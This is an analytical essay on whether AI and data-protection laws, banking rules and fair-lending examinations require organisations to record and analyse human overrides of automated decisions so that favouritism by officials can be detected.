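The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many that organisations use in hiring, education, lending and policing. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the output "in any particular situation" and stop the system. Article 14 sets no limit on the size or number of overrides and doesn't require a reason for them.

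The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for the organisations that use these systems. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and ensure that any input data they control is "relevant and sufficiently representative". The data requirement might cover a housing office where staff routinely invent illnesses, but it seems to concern the general quality of data more than one false tick on Vera's form.

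These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Some automated decisions will remain outside the Act even then. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its output from the data it receives. The city's formula simply adds up points that a committee chose, so it probably isn't an AI system, and an ordinary lottery isn't one either. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions aren't limited to AI systems.

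The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and consulted on them until 23 June 2026. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the draft a supplier can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a person who is unable to overturn the output. The main danger is again taken to be a person who can't override the system, though this doesn't mean that a supplier can avoid the category by adding someone who can.

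Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that regulators will struggle to verify whether an overseer can correct a system. They can see that an organisation appointed and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that the person will notice a mistake. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

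### Two people for a face match

The AI Act has one rule that resembles an anti-corruption safeguard. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most likely uses of the technology, if they consider it disproportionate.

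The Act requires two people to confirm a match separately because a false match can seriously harm someone. This does little to stop favours, since the second person doesn't have to be independent of the first. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. In the Munich bribery game, pairs of officials who could talk to each other were more corrupt than individuals.

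The rule also gives each of the two people a veto, which helps protect innocent people but makes it easier to let a guilty person go. If the camera correctly identifies a wanted man and one of the officers checking the match is his brother, that officer can protect him by refusing to confirm it, without anyone's agreement.

Such an officer would at least be on record, because the logs of these systems must identify the people who verified each result, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. Article 12 has no similar requirement for the other high-risk systems.

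### Overrides as a sign of health

The Dutch data protection regulator has published some of the most detailed advice on involving people in automated decisions. The consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), recommends giving reviewers enough time and information, the authority to overrule the algorithm, and the freedom to consider facts it leaves out. The regulator released the final version in July 2025.

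The draft suggests counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, as a starting point for further investigation, and occasionally giving them misleading data to see whether they notice. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final guidance still includes monitoring override rates. The main worry is a rate near zero, which could mean that reviewers are approving everything without thinking.

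The regulator gives the example of Polish employment offices, which introduced an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. A handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct the categories, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm. The regulator therefore warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm, and says reviewers should not suffer for honest mistakes.

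Records that could expose a caseworker's favouritism might also make honest caseworkers afraid to correct wrong results.

The draft considers some ways people can intervene badly. It warns about reviewers' own biases and gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. It doesn't discuss a reviewer who helps a friend.

The regulator shows the same priorities in its dealings with government. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked for a plan to ensure that when an algorithm flags someone as a risk, significant consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The Dutch tax authority, Belastingdienst, acknowledged the regulator's concern that such intervention did not always happen, or that the authority could not yet prove it did. The letter's four conditions deal with discrimination and harm to the people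 flagged, and none covers an inspector who looks carefully at a friend's file and lets him off.

### Do these laws give bad systems an alibi?

Green argues that people are poor at correcting algorithms, and that laws requiring human oversight can do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. A government can answer critics by saying that a person always has the final word. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame that person, often a junior employee with little say over either.

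Green surveyed 41 policies, which take three approaches. The least strict policies restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others stress that officials must be free to depart from an algorithm, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that oversight protects anyone.

Green would replace them with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that any human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the explanation and a democratic process had approved it. Green doesn't want to abandon human judgement or ban all government algorithms.

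One reply, in line with Laux's principles, is that bad oversight can be a reason to improve it. The Dutch regulator takes a similar view but accepts part of Green's point. It warns that focusing on human intervention can hide a more basic problem, such as an unethical decision or an algorithm that nobody should be using.

Defenders of the AI Act can also say that it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data quality and accuracy. And in at least one case, the child-maltreatment hotline, people with good information did resist wrong scores.

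Green seems right that a law shouldn't assume people can do a job when most of the evidence suggests they can't. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because we would need to know which algorithms governments would have rejected if they couldn't promise a human check. Some governments might have used the same algorithms with no check.

Green's argument also implies that a law presenting human discretion as a protection for the public may make favours look respectable. A caseworker who writes "exceptional need" beside her cousin's name can say that she considered individual circumstances the formula missed, as regulators want her to do. His proposal would help only if the public review covered how officials might abuse the override as well as whether they would use it competently.

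### What banks have to check

Since 2014, EU bank regulators have required something much closer to a check for favouritism. Some banks use their own models to rate borrowers, and the ratings affect how much capital those banks must hold against losses. If staff make a risky borrower look safe, the bank may hold too little capital.

Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and who may approve it. They must record each override and who was responsible, then analyse how those borrowers' loans performed, including the results of each person's overrides.

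Suppose 20 employees each move 100 borrowers into a grade where 1% should default. Nineteen of them have one default each, and the other has four. In total, 23 of the 2,000 borrowers default, or 1.15%, which is close to the expected rate. Only the breakdown by employee shows that one person's borrowers defaulted four times as often as expected. But an honest employee would have four or more defaults about 2% of the time, and among 20 honest employees there is nearly a one in three chance that at least one would, so the bank should read that employee's files before accusing her.

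The regulation covers inputs as well as outputs, so it applies to an officer who overrides the data instead of the rating. It doesn't guarantee that the bank will notice if an officer enters a false figure. For loans to companies, a separate article requires someone who doesn't directly benefit from granting the loan to complete or approve the rating. This requirement addresses the kind of incentive that the loan officers in the European bank study had.

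None of this is meant to protect rejected applicants. An undeserved upgrade for a friend will look like a success if the friend repays the loan. Like other outcome tests, the method wouldn't work for a housing list.

US regulators check overrides for signs of illegal discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. Under procedures that federal agencies issued jointly in 2009, examiners should watch for high rates of credit-score overrides, unclear guidance on when to make them, and poor records of the reasons. Examiners can compare applicants a lender approved despite a low score with similar applicants it refused.

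In July 2025 one of these agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, stopped examining banks for disparate impact, which means harm to a group from a policy that applies equally to everyone. That change should not end comparisons of overrides, because their purpose is to find lenders who treat similar people differently.

These comparisons can reveal favouritism only if it correlates with a characteristic the law covers. If a loan officer approves her friends, the comparison will detect it when her friends are mostly white and the applicants she refuses mostly aren't, even if she never thinks about race. It will miss her favouritism if her friends are as varied as everybody else.

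### General duties not to play favourites

Favouritism by public officials can be unlawful even if AI laws don't mention it. Dutch administrative law requires public bodies to act without bias and to stop staff with a personal interest from influencing a decision. US federal employees must not give preferential treatment to any person or private organisation. Washington's school chancellor was reprimanded under a general code of conduct, not a law about algorithms.

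Anti-corruption law covers fewer cases. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, for example, bribery involves offering, giving, requesting or accepting a financial or other advantage. If Vera pays the caseworker to put her first, both have probably committed a crime. If the caseworker puts Vera first because they are cousins, and neither asks for anything in return, the caseworker has broken her duty of impartiality, but the favour is hard to call a bribe.

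These duties apply whether an official decides by hand or uses a formula or a language model. They forbid favouritism but don't require the office to look for it. They usually depend on somebody complaining, which is a weakness because Daniel may not know that anyone moved him.

### Would the logs reveal a favour?

The table compares what each set of rules expressly requires.

| Rule | Record who made an override? | Analyse overrides person by person? |
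|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No | No |
| California's privacy regulations | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Only who verified a biometric match | No |
| EU bank capital rules, Article 172(3) | Yes | Yes |
| US fair-lending examinations | Examiners look for recorded reasons | Mainly by group |

Article 14 of the AI Act is about people correcting a system. Reading it as requiring an organisation to investigate those people would be a stretch, particularly when they favour individuals and not a group. Someone could still argue that it covers favouritism indirectly, because it says human oversight should reduce risks to fundamental rights, including those that arise from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Some officials will foreseeably help their friends, and discrimination against an ethnic group would threaten a fundamental right.

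The Act's logging rules may prove more useful. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* says the records are for spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring how it operates. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record. A supplier could probably comply with a log that includes every recommendation but not what an official did next, especially if she makes her decision in a separate program.

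Many organisations may also have little evidence about their overseers. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart. It recommends recording the reviewer's name and authority, and what triggers an intervention. With those records and the final result of each case, an office could look for officials whose overrides repeatedly help the same people.

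To detect favouritism, an organisation would need to keep its logs for long enough. Article 26 requires organisations to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The housing officer's 50 overrides included 12 for one agent's clients, far more than chance would explain. If those overrides took two years, six months of logs would contain only about 12 of them, with 3 for that agent's clients. Chance alone would produce 3 or more about 1% of the time, too often for the pattern to stand out among thousands of pairs of officers and agents.

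The city could ask its software supplier to log the ranking before and after each change, who made the change and why. The log should also include every edit to an applicant's data, as it did in the European bank's system. Data protection law limits how long the city can keep personal details, but the city could probably justify keeping them for two years if it wrote down why the analysis needs them. It should also tell its caseworkers that it will look at patterns across many cases and won't punish an honest mistake in any one of them. Otherwise they may conclude, as the staff in Poland did, that it's safest never to correct the computer.
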